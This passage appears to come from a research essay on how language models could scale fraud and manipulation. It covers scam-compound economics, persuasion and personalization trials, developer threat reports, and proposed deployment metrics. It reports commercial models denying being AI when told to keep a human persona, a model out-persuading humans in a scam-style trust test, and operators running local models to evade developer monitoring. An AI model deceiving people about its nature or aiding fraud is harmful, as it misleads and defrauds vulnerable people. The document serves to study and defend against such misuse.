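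Zhao and colleagues also found that the break helped people more if they had held an account for longer. The number of minutes they spent with AI each day made no difference to the benefit. This fits the idea that months of habit matter more than daily intensity, but people chose when to open their accounts, and early adopters may differ in other ways.

Trials of apps built for support or companionship have had different results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomized trial, loneliness fell faster among people who used a wellbeing app than among people who didn't, but the app had no effect on negative feelings. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting an AI companion every day relieved loneliness less than texting another person. The people who texted each other had met briefly beforehand, which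 may have contributed to the difference.

The longest follow-up study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But nearly two thirds of the participants had dropped out, and some people may have turned to chatbots because their friendships were already weakening.

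These results don't support a confident claim that heavy use makes the average person much more vulnerable. The randomized effects are small, and their direction depends on the product and on what people would otherwise be doing. However, an effect confined to one person in a hundred would barely change these averages, and a fraudster can succeed without deceiving the average user.

### When the requests grow

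Escalation is the part of long contact that leads most directly to large losses, and none of these trials tested it. In an invented example, a fraudster asks 1,000 trusting people for $500, and 100 pay. The fraudster then asks those 100 for $5,000, and 30 pay. Of those 30, nine go on to pay $50,000 each. The total is $650,000, of which $450,000 comes from nine people. An experiment that stopped after the first request would have measured only $50,000 of the losses.

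Two processes could produce those numbers. Paying $500 may have made people more willing to pay $5,000, perhaps because they had seen a false profit or wanted to protect what they had already put in. Or the nine might have paid $50,000 from the start, and the small requests only helped the fraudster find them, without making anyone easier to persuade. A researcher could distinguish the two by asking a randomly chosen group for the large payment straight away and counting how many agreed.

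In experiments on the foot-in-the-door technique, psychologists ask people for a small, harmless favour, then ask those who agreed for a larger one. On average, the small request explains only about 2% to 3% of the variation in whether people agree to the larger one, and nearly half of the studies find no effect or the opposite. That counts against the idea that small commitments reliably trap people. But studies of favours for strangers are weak evidence about payments to someone the victim has talked to every day for two months.

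The effects of repetition, relationship and escalation may also depend on one another. A stranger who asks for $50,000 will usually fail, but might succeed after befriending the person and starting with smaller requests. If the harm comes from the combination, trials that test one factor at a time could each find little effect and miss it. The table shows how much of the combination each trial tested.

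| Trial | Repetition | Relationship | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | Yes, but usually only a few brief mentions | Only familiarity with a useful assistant | No |
| Four weeks with warm or cold models | No single message to repeat | Yes | No |
| Two weeks without AI assistants | No | Only by interrupting existing habits | No |
| Six weeks with a wellbeing app | No attempt to win people to a position | Possibly, through regular supportive use | No |

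*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a 21-day trial of the companion app Replika, also focused on relationships. Its final survey covered topics such as loneliness, self-esteem and social life, but not whether people would do what the chatbot asked. A week-long experiment on trust, covered in the section on automation, more closely resembles fraud.

The claim that persistence drives harm therefore still rests mainly on fraud records, in which long contact goes together with wealthier victims and practised criminals. The trials narrow the claim. They show that a few scattered mentions do little, even over two months, and that regular conversation can build attachment even as people enjoy it less. They did not test serious financial harm, since the researchers paid the participants and no chatbot tried to take their savings.

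## Who is reached: personalization and vulnerability

In fraud records, wealthy victims tend to have longer contact with fraudsters, partly because fraudsters choose whom to keep contacting. They can exploit differences between people through personalization, fitting the message to the person, or through selection, giving everyone much the same message and looking for the people it works on.

Selection depends on reach. A fraudster who needs to find one susceptible person in a thousand has to contact thousands of people but doesn't have to be especially persuasive. Personalization depends more on the kind of skill that capability tests try to measure. If most of the harm comes from selection, that supports the view that reach matters more than capability.

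### How fraud offices choose people

Workers in the compounds continue only with people who seem to have money and be open to a relationship. According to Gressel and colleagues, the workers see loneliness, quick replies and a lack of skepticism as good signs. In the first few conversations they collect basic facts about the person's life, and the team then decides whether to go on. They drop people who rarely answer or keep voicing doubts. This sorting continues during the trust-building stage, so most of the labour goes to people likely to pay a lot.

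A high success rate late in a fraud is therefore hard to interpret. If specialists persuade 20 of the 50 people handed to them, that 40% depends on both how the office picked the 50 and how good the specialists are.

The opening messages of scams can be very similar. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analysed mobile scam messages posted on Reddit and found that over 95% resembled others in meaning but not in sentence structure. Varied wording makes scams harder to detect automatically, but it doesn't tailor a message to its recipient. The sample probably leaves out the most convincing scams, since people tend to post the ones they have recognized.

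### Why an implausible message can pay

Emails promising a share of a hidden fortune often claim to come from Nigeria, although many people now associate the country with this fraud. In an online catalogue of such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and 34% mentioned another West African country. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why the senders don't invent a more believable story, which would presumably bring more replies.

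Herley answers that fraudsters don't want more replies. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but answering each reply takes work, and most people who reply back out before paying. An absurd story puts off skeptics before the fraudster has spent any time answering them.

The model behind this answer uses three quantities:

- *d* is the share of people who are "viable", meaning that the fraud would work on them and make a profit.
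- *G* is the net gain from each viable person.
- *C* is the cost of each false lead, a person the fraudster pursues for nothing.

If the fraudster pursues everyone, the average profit per person is

d × G − (1 − d) × C

This is above zero only if d is greater than C ÷ (G + C). If 1% of people are viable, for example, the gain from each viable person must be more than 99 times the cost of a false lead.

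Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraudster's believable email draws 10,000 replies, and that 50 of those people (0.5%) would eventually pay. Each of the 50 brings in $2,000 after costs, and each of the other 9,950 costs the fraudster $20 in labour. The fraudster makes $100,000 from the 50 but spends $199,000 on the rest, losing $99,000. To break even, about 1% of the people who reply would have to pay (20 ÷ 2,020).

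Now suppose an absurd version of the email puts off 98% of the people who would never pay and 40% of those who would. It draws 229 replies, 30 from people who will pay. The fraudster makes $60,000 from those 30, spends $3,980 on the other 199, and ends up with $56,020. The 20 people who were put off but would have paid lose nothing, because the fraudster can't afford to look for them.

Herley shows that this kind of protection can be strong. In one calculation, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, and the attacker can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time. If the viable share of the population falls from 10% to 1%, the number of victims falls almost 24-fold rather than tenfold, because the attacker also has to become choosier. Learning to choose well takes many past victims, which a large fraud office has and a small operation doesn't. This is another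 way reach produces skill.

The model fits the emails but doesn't prove what their senders were thinking, and some may have copied emails that others were using. Romance-baiting offices do the opposite. They open with something as ordinary as a text to a "wrong number" and pick out likely victims afterwards. That also fits the model, because offices that use trafficked workers spend little on each false lead.

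### When a conversation costs almost nothing

The table keeps everything else in the invented example the same and lowers the cost of a false lead.

| Cost of each false lead | Profit from the believable email | Profit from the absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$99,000 | $56,020 |
| $5 | $50,250 | $59,005 |
| $1 | $90,050 | $59,801 |
| $0.10 | $99,005 | $59,980 |
| $0 | $100,000 | $60,000 |

Once a false lead costs less than about $4.10, the believable email makes more money. A fraudster who switches to it gets 50 victims instead of 30 and draws 10,000 people into conversation instead of 229. The number of victims rises without anyone becoming more persuasive, because it is now worthwhile to talk to thousands of people who will mostly say no. A model no better than a human at persuasion could therefore increase harm by two thirds in this example, and a test of its persuasive skill would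 show nothing unusual.

For simple frauds, the cost of talking is already very low. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten language models play a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. Running both sides of 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each. The same models played the buyers, so this is evidence of what a short conversation costs, not of how often real people would pay. Weeks of romance-baiting would cost more, but *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out that language models, unlike people, get cheaper over time.

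Fraud will still have other costs as the cost of talking falls to zero. In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley argues that cost is what mainly limits attackers, and that if attacks were really free, criminals would attack everyone all the time. Even if conversation becomes nearly free, a thief will still have to move the money out of reach before a bank reverses the transfer, and steps like this will then limit fraud more than labour does.

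Automating scam conversations would also weaken one defence. Herley suggested giving fraudsters more false leads by creating fake targets who seem promising but never pay. This works by wasting labour, so it does little damage to a fraudster who uses a model to hold the conversations. Fake targets might still help gather information about the fraud, a use that *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) examines.

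### Does it help to fit the message to the person?

Most experiments on personalization have given a model a few facts about someone and asked it to tailor an argument to that person. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments in the United States, with 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view. Some people read a generic message, while others read one written for them using details such as their age, religion, income, occupation, city and party, which the model was told not to mention openly. Two further groups had a six-turn conversation with the model, and control groups read or chatted about board games.

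The arguments generally moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the customized message did not do measurably better than the generic one. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they might have missed a gain of 1 point, which would be a quarter or more of the whole effect. A gain of that size seems unlikely, at least for politics, because personalization added less than half a point on average in the much larger experiments published in *Science*.

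Outside politics the results vary more. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), 658 people in the first experiment and 642 in the second read short charity appeals and could donate a 10-cent bonus. Some appeals matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some matched a different kind of person. Personalization helped in the second experiment. In the first, appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse. A persuader who guesses wrongly about someone may therefore do worse than one who sends a generic message.

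Tailoring can also backfire when it is obvious. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide on a budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. Everyone saw the experts' recommendation, then talked to an assistant that argued against it. For some people, the assistant announced that it would explain things in terms of their job, studies or hobbies. This made it less persuasive, and so did a warm tone with praise and emojis. Using both together recovered some of the lost persuasiveness, but the plain, untailored assistant persuaded people most. A competent manipulator would presumably not announce the tailoring.

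The best-known result in favour of personalization comes from a study of 900 people by Salvi and colleagues. GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than human debaters without that information. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the study as evidence that personalization is a "decisive factor", but the comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much of the difference came from personalization.

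### Five days of personal advice

A few experiments have let a model accumulate information about someone over several conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Google DeepMind, had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the model kept summaries of the earlier conversations. For another, it had a profile based on a long survey participants had filled in beforehand about their personality, life events and habits. For the third, it started each day with no information about the participants.

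Over the week, people felt closer to the model and increasingly saw it as competent and useful, with similar changes in all three groups. Closeness averaged 4.22 with the survey profile, 4.18 with memory and 4.16 with neither, while each extra session added about 0.15 in every group. In this experiment, returning for another day's session mattered more than whether the model had information about the user.

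Personalization did make a few differences that could matter to a manipulator:

- **Sharing information.** People revealed more about themselves each day in every group, and the number of disclosures rose about 60% faster when the model had memory. Yet people in that group didn't rate their conversations as any more intimate, so they may not have noticed how much they were sharing.
- **Accepting suggestions.** At the end, the model proposed unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Neither form of personalization led people to accept more of the impossible ones. People whose model had memory did accept somewhat more of the plausible ones.
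- **Asking other people.** After five days, people felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except that the survey group stayed as willing as before to ask friends and experts. The study had no group that went without AI, so something else could have caused the drop.

The researchers didn't correct the first two of these results for the number of comparisons they made, so either could be a fluke. If they hold up, they suggest that memory helps a manipulator mostly by getting people to talk. It would also matter that people became less comfortable with human advisers, because a friend or a bank clerk is often best placed to spot a fraud.

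### What months of contact could reveal

None of these experiments tests the kind of knowledge a fraudster has after two months of talking to a victim. Millions of people share the same age, party and occupation, and a good generic argument already suits most of them. A long conversation reveals things a survey rarely would, such as which relative the person is ashamed to disappoint, when a pension payment arrives, or what excuse they accepted the last time a promise was broken.

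A fraudster can also use this knowledge differently from a political persuader, who has a fixed position to argue for and can change only how to present it. The fraudster can invent whatever pretext suits the victim, and choose when to ask and how much to ask for. Over many weeks, the fraudster can also learn what works on that particular person, which isn't possible with a single message based on a profile.

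Argyle and colleagues caution that customization might work better with harder-to-obtain information or repeated contact. Teeny and Matz, whose work Yazan and colleagues discuss, argue that tailoring to a trait shouldn't help unless the trait matters to the person, and that moral values or personality should work better than demographics. Akbulut and colleagues note that they tested only summaries and survey answers, and that a model with access to someone's emails, calendar or browsing history might have different effects.

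These are reasons to doubt that the small effects of personalization in politics would carry over to long frauds, but they aren't evidence that deep personalization works. Fraudsters may gain little from the details they collect, apart from learning who has money and who is lonely. Five days of memory made no difference to closeness, which slightly supports that possibility, but those days included at most 100 minutes of conversation, with a model meant to be helpful.

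Squire's simulation contains a simpler kind of tailoring. Three types of simulated buyer paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations where the seller went along with the scam. A "guarded" buyer, who wanted evidence that the seller was a findable person, paid in only 21%. Some models made up a name or phone number for this buyer. Kimi K3 gave an invented number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. The result was partly built in, since Squire had told the guarded buyer to accept such evidence. Still, it shows that a persuader may gain more from answering a person's particular doubt than from knowing their age or hobbies, and answering that doubt takes skill.

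### Who loses most to fraud

The people who are easiest to deceive are often not the ones with the most to lose.

Which age group seems to need the most protection from fraud depends on whether we count victims or dollars lost. In US Federal Trade Commission figures from the early 2020s, people in their twenties who reported a fraud were nearly twice as likely as people in their seventies to say they had lost money. But when people over 80 lost money, they typically lost at least three times as much as people in their twenties. The higher rate of reported losses among people in their twenties doesn't prove that they are easier to deceive, because older people may be more willing to report an attempt that failed.

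Isolation seems to raise the chance of being deceived. In a 2013 analysis of a large survey of older Americans, Lichtenberg, Stickney and Paulson found that 14% of those who were both the most depressed and the least satisfied with their social lives had experienced fraud in the previous five years, compared with 4.1% of everyone else. Respondents were asked about their social needs and past fraud at the same time, so the fraud may have made some of them withdrawn. Because the group at highest risk was small, most victims were outside it.

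The evidence on recent loss, such as a bereavement or divorce, is weaker. Surveys have found that fraud victims report more such losses than other people do. But victims trying to understand what happened to them may be more likely to remember these events or think them important.

Wealthy people have more to lose, but wealth alone doesn't make someone a good target. Herley notes that attacking the richest people in the world "is not a sure path to wealth", because the attacker also has to get the money out. People who have already lost money to fraud may be better targets, because they may be more likely to fall for a second fraud that offers to recover their losses.

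A romance-baiting office looks for people who are both susceptible and well off, and such people are rare. Suppose 2% of people would trust an online stranger with their savings, 10% have more than $100,000, and the two traits are unrelated. Only 0.2% of people then have both. An office that contacts a million people would reach about 2,000 of them, while one that contacts 500 would reach about one. This may be the strongest link between reach and severe harm, because contacting more people gives an office more victims and lets its best workers focus on the few who would lose the most.

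Most of the evidence on who loses money to fraud comes from the United States. These patterns may differ elsewhere, given how much the results of Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments varied between countries.

### How an average hides harm to a few

Experiments usually report the average effect on everyone who took part, which is a poor guide to harm that falls on very few people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot causes one user in 1,000 to lose $50,000 and has no effect on anyone else. Among a million users, 1,000 people lose a total of $50 million, but the average loss is $50 per user. If the chatbot also raises those 1,000 people's trust in it by 50 points on a scale from 0 to 100, average trust across all users rises by 0.05 points, far too little for an experiment of ordinary size to detect.

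An experiment with 1,000 randomly chosen users has a 37% chance of including nobody the chatbot would harm in this way. Researchers would need about 3,000 users for a 95% chance of including at least one such person. With only one, they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had caused the loss.

Paid samples make this problem worse if the people at greatest risk are less likely to sign up. If they are a tenth as likely as others to sign up, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none of them rises from 37% to about 90%.

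Studies probably include too few such people. Half of the participants in *Tailored to you* were 32 or younger, and a retired person with large savings has little reason to complete daily surveys for $20 an hour. People who take part in many studies are used to online tasks and may have learned to expect some deception. Researchers also exclude some people for good reasons. Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment in which 22 people made friends with a human and a language model. They recruited participants from a university community and its networks, and screened out people in severe distress.

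Paid samples include some people who might be vulnerable. In *Tailored to you*, a quarter of participants reported a long-term health condition or disability, and 13% were unemployed and looking for work. But the people a fraud office most wants have several traits at once, and a sample can include a fair number of people with each trait and almost nobody with all of them.

Researchers could deliberately recruit isolated or recently bereaved people and report the largest changes as well as the average. That would improve the chance of finding an effect, but an ethics board would be least willing to let researchers deceive the people who could tell them most about severe harm.

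## Does automation turn capability into reach?

A fraud office needs hundreds of workers because it has to talk to thousands of people to find the few who have money and are trusting. If a language model did the talking, one person with a laptop might reach as many people as the whole office and write to each of them for as long. Only a capable model could do this, so critics who treat reach as an alternative to capability may be overlooking that capability can produce reach.

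The definitions used so far count the ability to hold thousands of conversations as reach. This avoids the objection but doesn't answer it, because a choice of definitions can't settle a question about causes. If capable models make mass contact cheap, a developer who releases one increases reach, whatever we call the ability.

Capability probably increases reach at a threshold rather than gradually. Spammers could contact millions of people long before language models existed, but in Herley's model, the expensive part is answering the replies. A language model that loses track of a conversation after ten messages doesn't help with that, while one that can keep going for a month can hold as many conversations as its operator will pay for. Past that threshold, more capability adds little to reach, which then depends more on whether running the model costs less than paying the workers it would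 replace.

### How the compounds use language models

From late 2024 into 2025, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 compound insiders about AI, and all 34 said that workers used ChatGPT every day. Most of this was copying and pasting. Workers had the model rewrite rough drafts in a particular tone, such as an upper-class professional's, and translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Portuguese and Italian. They also pasted in victims' messages and asked for replies. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government.

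Automation was much rarer. Some compounds used models to vary the "wrong number" texts that open a conversation, and a few were running small trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. The researchers classed these practices as "emerging", meaning that fewer than 35% of the interviewees described them. They heard of no compound that had handed the whole trust-building stage to a model. Ling Li, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that AI already wrote and sent the first messages in some centres and might eventually take over the later steps.

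Even copying and pasting a model's output extends reach, because it lets a worker court someone whose language they don't speak. But the number of conversations still depends on the number of workers, each of whom handles dozens at a time.

Gressel and colleagues list four reasons for a syndicate to automate more of its work. A model might cost less than workers, hold more conversations at once, operate without a building that police could raid, and win more trust. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying a developer for automated access to a model.

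### Forced labour against falling prices

That comparison goes out of date quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

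Suppose that in mid-2025 a model cost ten times as much as a trafficked worker for the same conversations. If its price fell 13-fold a year, then after 18 months it would cost about a fifth as much as the worker. At the slower rate, it would still cost nearly twice as much. Nobody has measured how fast the price of keeping up a convincing friendship for a month is falling, and mathematics benchmarks may be a poor guide to it.

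A rough break-even price is easier to work out. A worker who writes one message a minute for 16 hours a day produces about 28,800 messages a month. If holding, feeding and guarding that worker costs $500 a month (an invented figure), each message costs 1.7 cents. That is slightly more than the 1.5 cents an entire short conversation cost in Squire's simulation. Long conversations cost more per message because the model must process a longer history each time, but the operator can reduce this cost by replacing old messages with summaries.

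So on price alone, models have probably become competitive for at least some of this work. But a syndicate that switches to them also has to pay engineers, replace accounts that developers close, and decide what to do with the workforce it already controls. If its workers use ChatGPT instead, the syndicate gets much of the benefit of automation without these problems.

### Has the balance tipped?

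By the summer of 2026, there was no sign that syndicates were recruiting fewer people, as they should be if models were replacing forced labour on a large scale. Neal Jetton, who leads Interpol's cybercrime directorate, said that trafficking into scam centres had not fallen, although he expected syndicates to need fewer "worker bees" over time (The Star, *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims*, 2026). In July, the UN's migration agency warned that its caseload was growing and that many of the people trafficked were educated English speakers (Associated Press, *Criminal gangs increasingly lure people to work in online scam centers*, 2026). *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds* (Scherling, 2026) describes workers forced to defraud people for up to 19 hours a day.

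Syndicates also still want people who speak particular languages, even though translation is one of the things models do best. DVB (2026) reports that operators were increasingly looking for recruits from outside Asia, and that investigators had identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in the compounds. Voice and video calls may be part of the reason, since workers can't paste speech into a chatbot as they can a text message.

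This evidence counts against the idea that models have already made the workers redundant. It doesn't show that automation has failed, because a growing industry could hire more people and automate more conversations in the same year.

AI may even be keeping forced labour competitive with full automation. Interpol's analysts say recruiters can now produce a realistic job advertisement within seconds, without the mistakes that used to reveal fakes. C4ADS (2026), a research organization working with the Associated Press, examined commercial software used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One product translated between more than 100 languages. Another managed conversations on 15 platforms, with automated replies and a system for passing victims from one scammer to the next. A third used more than 20 AI models to analyse how employees behaved. Tools like these make workers cheaper to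 recruit, easier to control and able to handle more victims, so a fully automated system has to compete with cheaper labour than before.

The developers' threat reports mostly describe the same mixture. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that was adding AI to its existing routine. A second Cambodian network, which OpenAI banned in 2026, used ChatGPT for personas, translation and messages to targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) adds that members used it to advertise jobs for "chatters", people hired to chat, and to keep records of workers' debts and fines.

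OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a third case, which went further. "Date Bait" was a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. Paid social media advertisements led them to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where both automation and human operators continued it. Finally, a "mentor" used ChatGPT to write messages pressing the victim for larger and larger payments. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but bases that estimate on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI also judges that how a scam reaches its targets contributes significantly to its success, however much AI the scammers use. In this case, the targeted advertisements seem to have brought in much of the audience.

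### Twenty-five thousand people in two weeks

The clearest evidence that a model can supply reach comes from dating apps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 of them for American users and advertised them as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles were AI personas that ran on Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages.

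That is roughly 94 messages per person, or seven a day. To write that many by hand, the studio would have needed about 175 people, each writing one message a minute for 16 hours every day. The studio was in contact with perhaps a hundred times as many people as the operations in the OpenAI cases, which seem to have involved hundreds of targets at a time.

The studio also recruited real people through an invitation system and mixed their profiles in with the artificial ones. These recruits handled live video calls and followed users back on social media, which made the apps look authentic. For text messages, they mostly chose from replies that a weaker model suggested.

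The studio didn't need an exceptionally persuasive model. Anthropic found no use of its most powerful models in the fraud cases it describes, and it says the studio used no new techniques for misusing a model. Its scale was unusual, however. Users made small payments to send more messages, so the studio made money from the conversation itself and never had to persuade anyone to make a large investment. The case is therefore strong evidence about reach and persistence, but weak evidence about severe losses. Anthropic doesn't report how much users spent in total, and the average user probably spent far less than a romance-baiting victim loses.

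Fraud that charges by the message now seems to rely more on automation than on workers. In romance-baiting, the evidence from 2026 shows that workers have better tools and that the early stages are partly automated, but no compound is known to operate without workers.

### A week with a person and a model

Automated conversation is useful to a fraudster only if people come to trust the partner. Gressel and colleagues tested whether they do in an experiment that resembled the trust-building stage of a romance-baiting fraud. They enrolled 32 volunteers, mostly from a university community, for what they called a study of how people form relationships online. Ten dropped out, and the other 22 each spent a week texting two partners over WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants believed both partners were people, but one was a language model.

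Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks, although the relationship stayed platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

Participants also trusted the model more overall, with the clearest differences in emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The model also scored higher on how reliable the partner seemed and on trust in online contact, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants sent the model 70% to 80% of all their messages. They described it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive".

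The gap in compliance could be due to chance. How often chance alone would produce a gap this large depends on how many people installed both apps. It would happen about 3% of the time if everyone who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the model's, and about 18% of the time if no one agreed to both.

The requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the model recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some people may have preferred the productivity app. A larger sample wouldn't solve this problem, because the model always made one request and the humans always made the other, but swapping the apps for half of the participants would have solved it.

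The human partners were beginners with six hours of training who chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, while compound workers have months of practice and work under threat. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better. The experiment therefore shows that a model can outperform a novice at making friends by text, but not whether it can outperform the experienced scammers it would replace.

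The ten withdrawals could not have made one group more trusting than the other, because each participant talked to both partners. Even if all ten had refused both requests, the model would still have persuaded 31% and the humans 13%. But the results apply only to those who stayed, and people who enjoy texting strangers are probably less likely to quit. The team also told participants how long to talk each day, so the experiment can't show how many people would have answered a first message or kept replying.

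A week may be closer to the length of a real scam than it seems. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) reports that Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who was trafficked to a centre in Myanmar, had four days to make each victim fall in love. The harmless app is less realistic, because installing one costs nothing, and many people would do that for a friend but wouldn't send that friend their savings.

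Despite these weaknesses, the experiment supports the modest conclusion that models available in 2025 could keep up a friendly text relationship for a week with people who thought they were texting a human, at least as well as briefly trained people could. A model has to be able to do this before it can add much reach. The advantage seems to have come partly from constant attention, which a model can give to everyone at once but a worker with dozens of victims can't. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with champion debaters, the AI's lead came from long, fast messages, which would give it away in a chat between friends. In this experiment, the model did well while texting more like a person.

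### The remaining human stages

Automating one stage of a fraud moves the bottleneck to the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that workers in a scam compound win the trust of 80 people a month, and that its specialists have time to press 100 people for money. If a model takes over the workers' job and wins the trust of 800, the specialists can still handle only 100, so the number of people pressed for money rises by just 25%. The specialists could pick the richest 100 of the 800, though, which would raise the average loss.

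To get the full benefit of automated conversation, the syndicate would need more specialists or a model that could do their job. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the final stage was too important to leave to automation. In Date Bait, too, human operators remained involved to the end, though ChatGPT wrote many of their messages. A model persuasive enough to replace the specialists would remove the limit set by their number. This is the best argument for continuing to test how persuasive models are.

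### What a persuasion score would register

The objection is right that capability helps produce reach. Without capable models, the dating-app studio could not have kept 25,000 people in conversation. If "capability" includes everything a model can do, then much of the reach of automated fraud comes from capability, and it makes little sense to ask which matters more.

A persuasion test may not measure the relevant capability. The table lists the abilities that seem to matter most for scale, along with persuasive skill for comparison.

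| Ability | What it does for a fraudster | Would a test of one conversation show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running cheaply | Makes it worthwhile to talk to more people, for longer | No, because the result is the same at any price |
| Writing many languages | Opens up victims in more countries | Only if testers repeat it in each language |
| Remembering earlier conversations | Allows one relationship to last for weeks | No, because one session requires little memory |
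| Passing as human | Makes a friendship or romance believable | Only if participants think the model is a person |
| Persuasive skill | Raises the chance of success with each person | Yes, at least for the kind of request tested |

A new model could improve on all of the first four without scoring higher on a persuasion test. It could even score lower than its predecessor and still be more useful to a fraudster if it cost a tenth as much to run.

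The four abilities aren't equally demanding, and memory may matter less than it seems to. The model in the week-long experiment sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, and people accepted its apology for being forgetful. In *Tailored to you*, memory made no difference to how close people felt to the model after five days. A patchy memory is apparently enough for fraud, though a model that remembered nothing would presumably be unable to sustain most relationships.

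A model also seems to pass as human more easily than one might expect, at least by text. Some participants suspected the model during the week, mostly because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was a person. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Either the clues had been there all along or participants reinterpreted the week in hindsight. A warning beforehand might have helped them, but people can't easily rely on a model to give one. When instructed to keep up a human persona, commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all denied being AI every time the researchers asked. Commercial content filters also missed simulated romance-baiting conversations, because the messages read like ordinary friendly chat.

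Developers could test most of these abilities before release. They could measure what a month of conversation costs, repeat trials in several languages, or run a larger version of the week-long experiment with experienced human partners and identical requests. Google DeepMind's threshold could partly account for these abilities, because an average persuader could cause additional harm by talking to far more people.

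### Models that run out of sight

Some operations already run models on their own machines, where the models' developers can't monitor them. Anthropic describes a customer who used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so closing the customer's account did not stop it. OpenAI also found evidence that a Chinese influence operation was using locally run models. Neither case involved fraud, but a fraudster could also run models locally.

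Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several general measures. The conversational model in the trust experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from early 2025, so if that lag held, anyone with a good gaming computer could run a comparable model by 2026. The match may be imperfect, because those measures cover knowledge and reasoning more than the ability to make friends.

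OpenAI and Anthropic can describe only operations that used their own services at some point, so a fraud that ran entirely on a local model wouldn't appear in their threat reports. It also wouldn't appear in the trafficking figures, because it wouldn't need a compound.

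## What to measure once a model is in use

Most manipulation at scale leaves records somewhere. Even a fraud that runs on a local model has to send its messages over a network and get its money out of a bank. A deployment-level metric is a measure of a system in real use, computed from such records. Velez and colleagues conclude from their eight-week trial that evaluations should measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, as well as how persuasive it is.

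### Six metrics and their flaws

| Metric | Formula | Data source | Known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | Number of different people who receive at least one manipulative message in a month | Developers' logs for their own users, messaging services' logs for strangers | A developer can't see who receives text that a user copies elsewhere |
| Persuasive share | Conversations in which the model tries to change someone's beliefs or behaviour ÷ all conversations | A second model that labels a random sample | Most persuasion is harmless, and labelling errors can outnumber real cases |
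| Contact per person | Manipulative conversations ÷ people exposed, along with the number of days from first to last | Account histories | An average hides the few people with very long contact |
| Personal-detail share | Replies that use a stored fact about the person ÷ all replies | Logs of the model's memory feature | Such replies are usually helpful, and fraudsters can keep their own notes |
| Concentration | Vulnerable people's share of all exposure ÷ their share of all users | Signs of distress in conversations, or surveys of volunteers | Collecting the data intrudes on privacy |
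| Confirmed losses per million users | Confirmed losses linked to the model ÷ number of users × 1,000,000 | Complaints, bank records and police records | The data come late, miss many victims and rarely identify the model |

Counting the people exposed is hardest in fraud, because the account holder is usually the fraudster. OpenAI has reported that scammers paste their targets' messages into ChatGPT and ask for replies. In these cases, a count of users includes the scammers but not their targets.

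The persuasive share resembles the laboratory measure of propensity that Akbulut and colleagues used, but a developer would have to decide whether to count replies, as they did, or whole conversations. For example, if one of the ten replies in a conversation contains a false promise, the manipulative share is 10% when counting replies and 100% when counting conversations.

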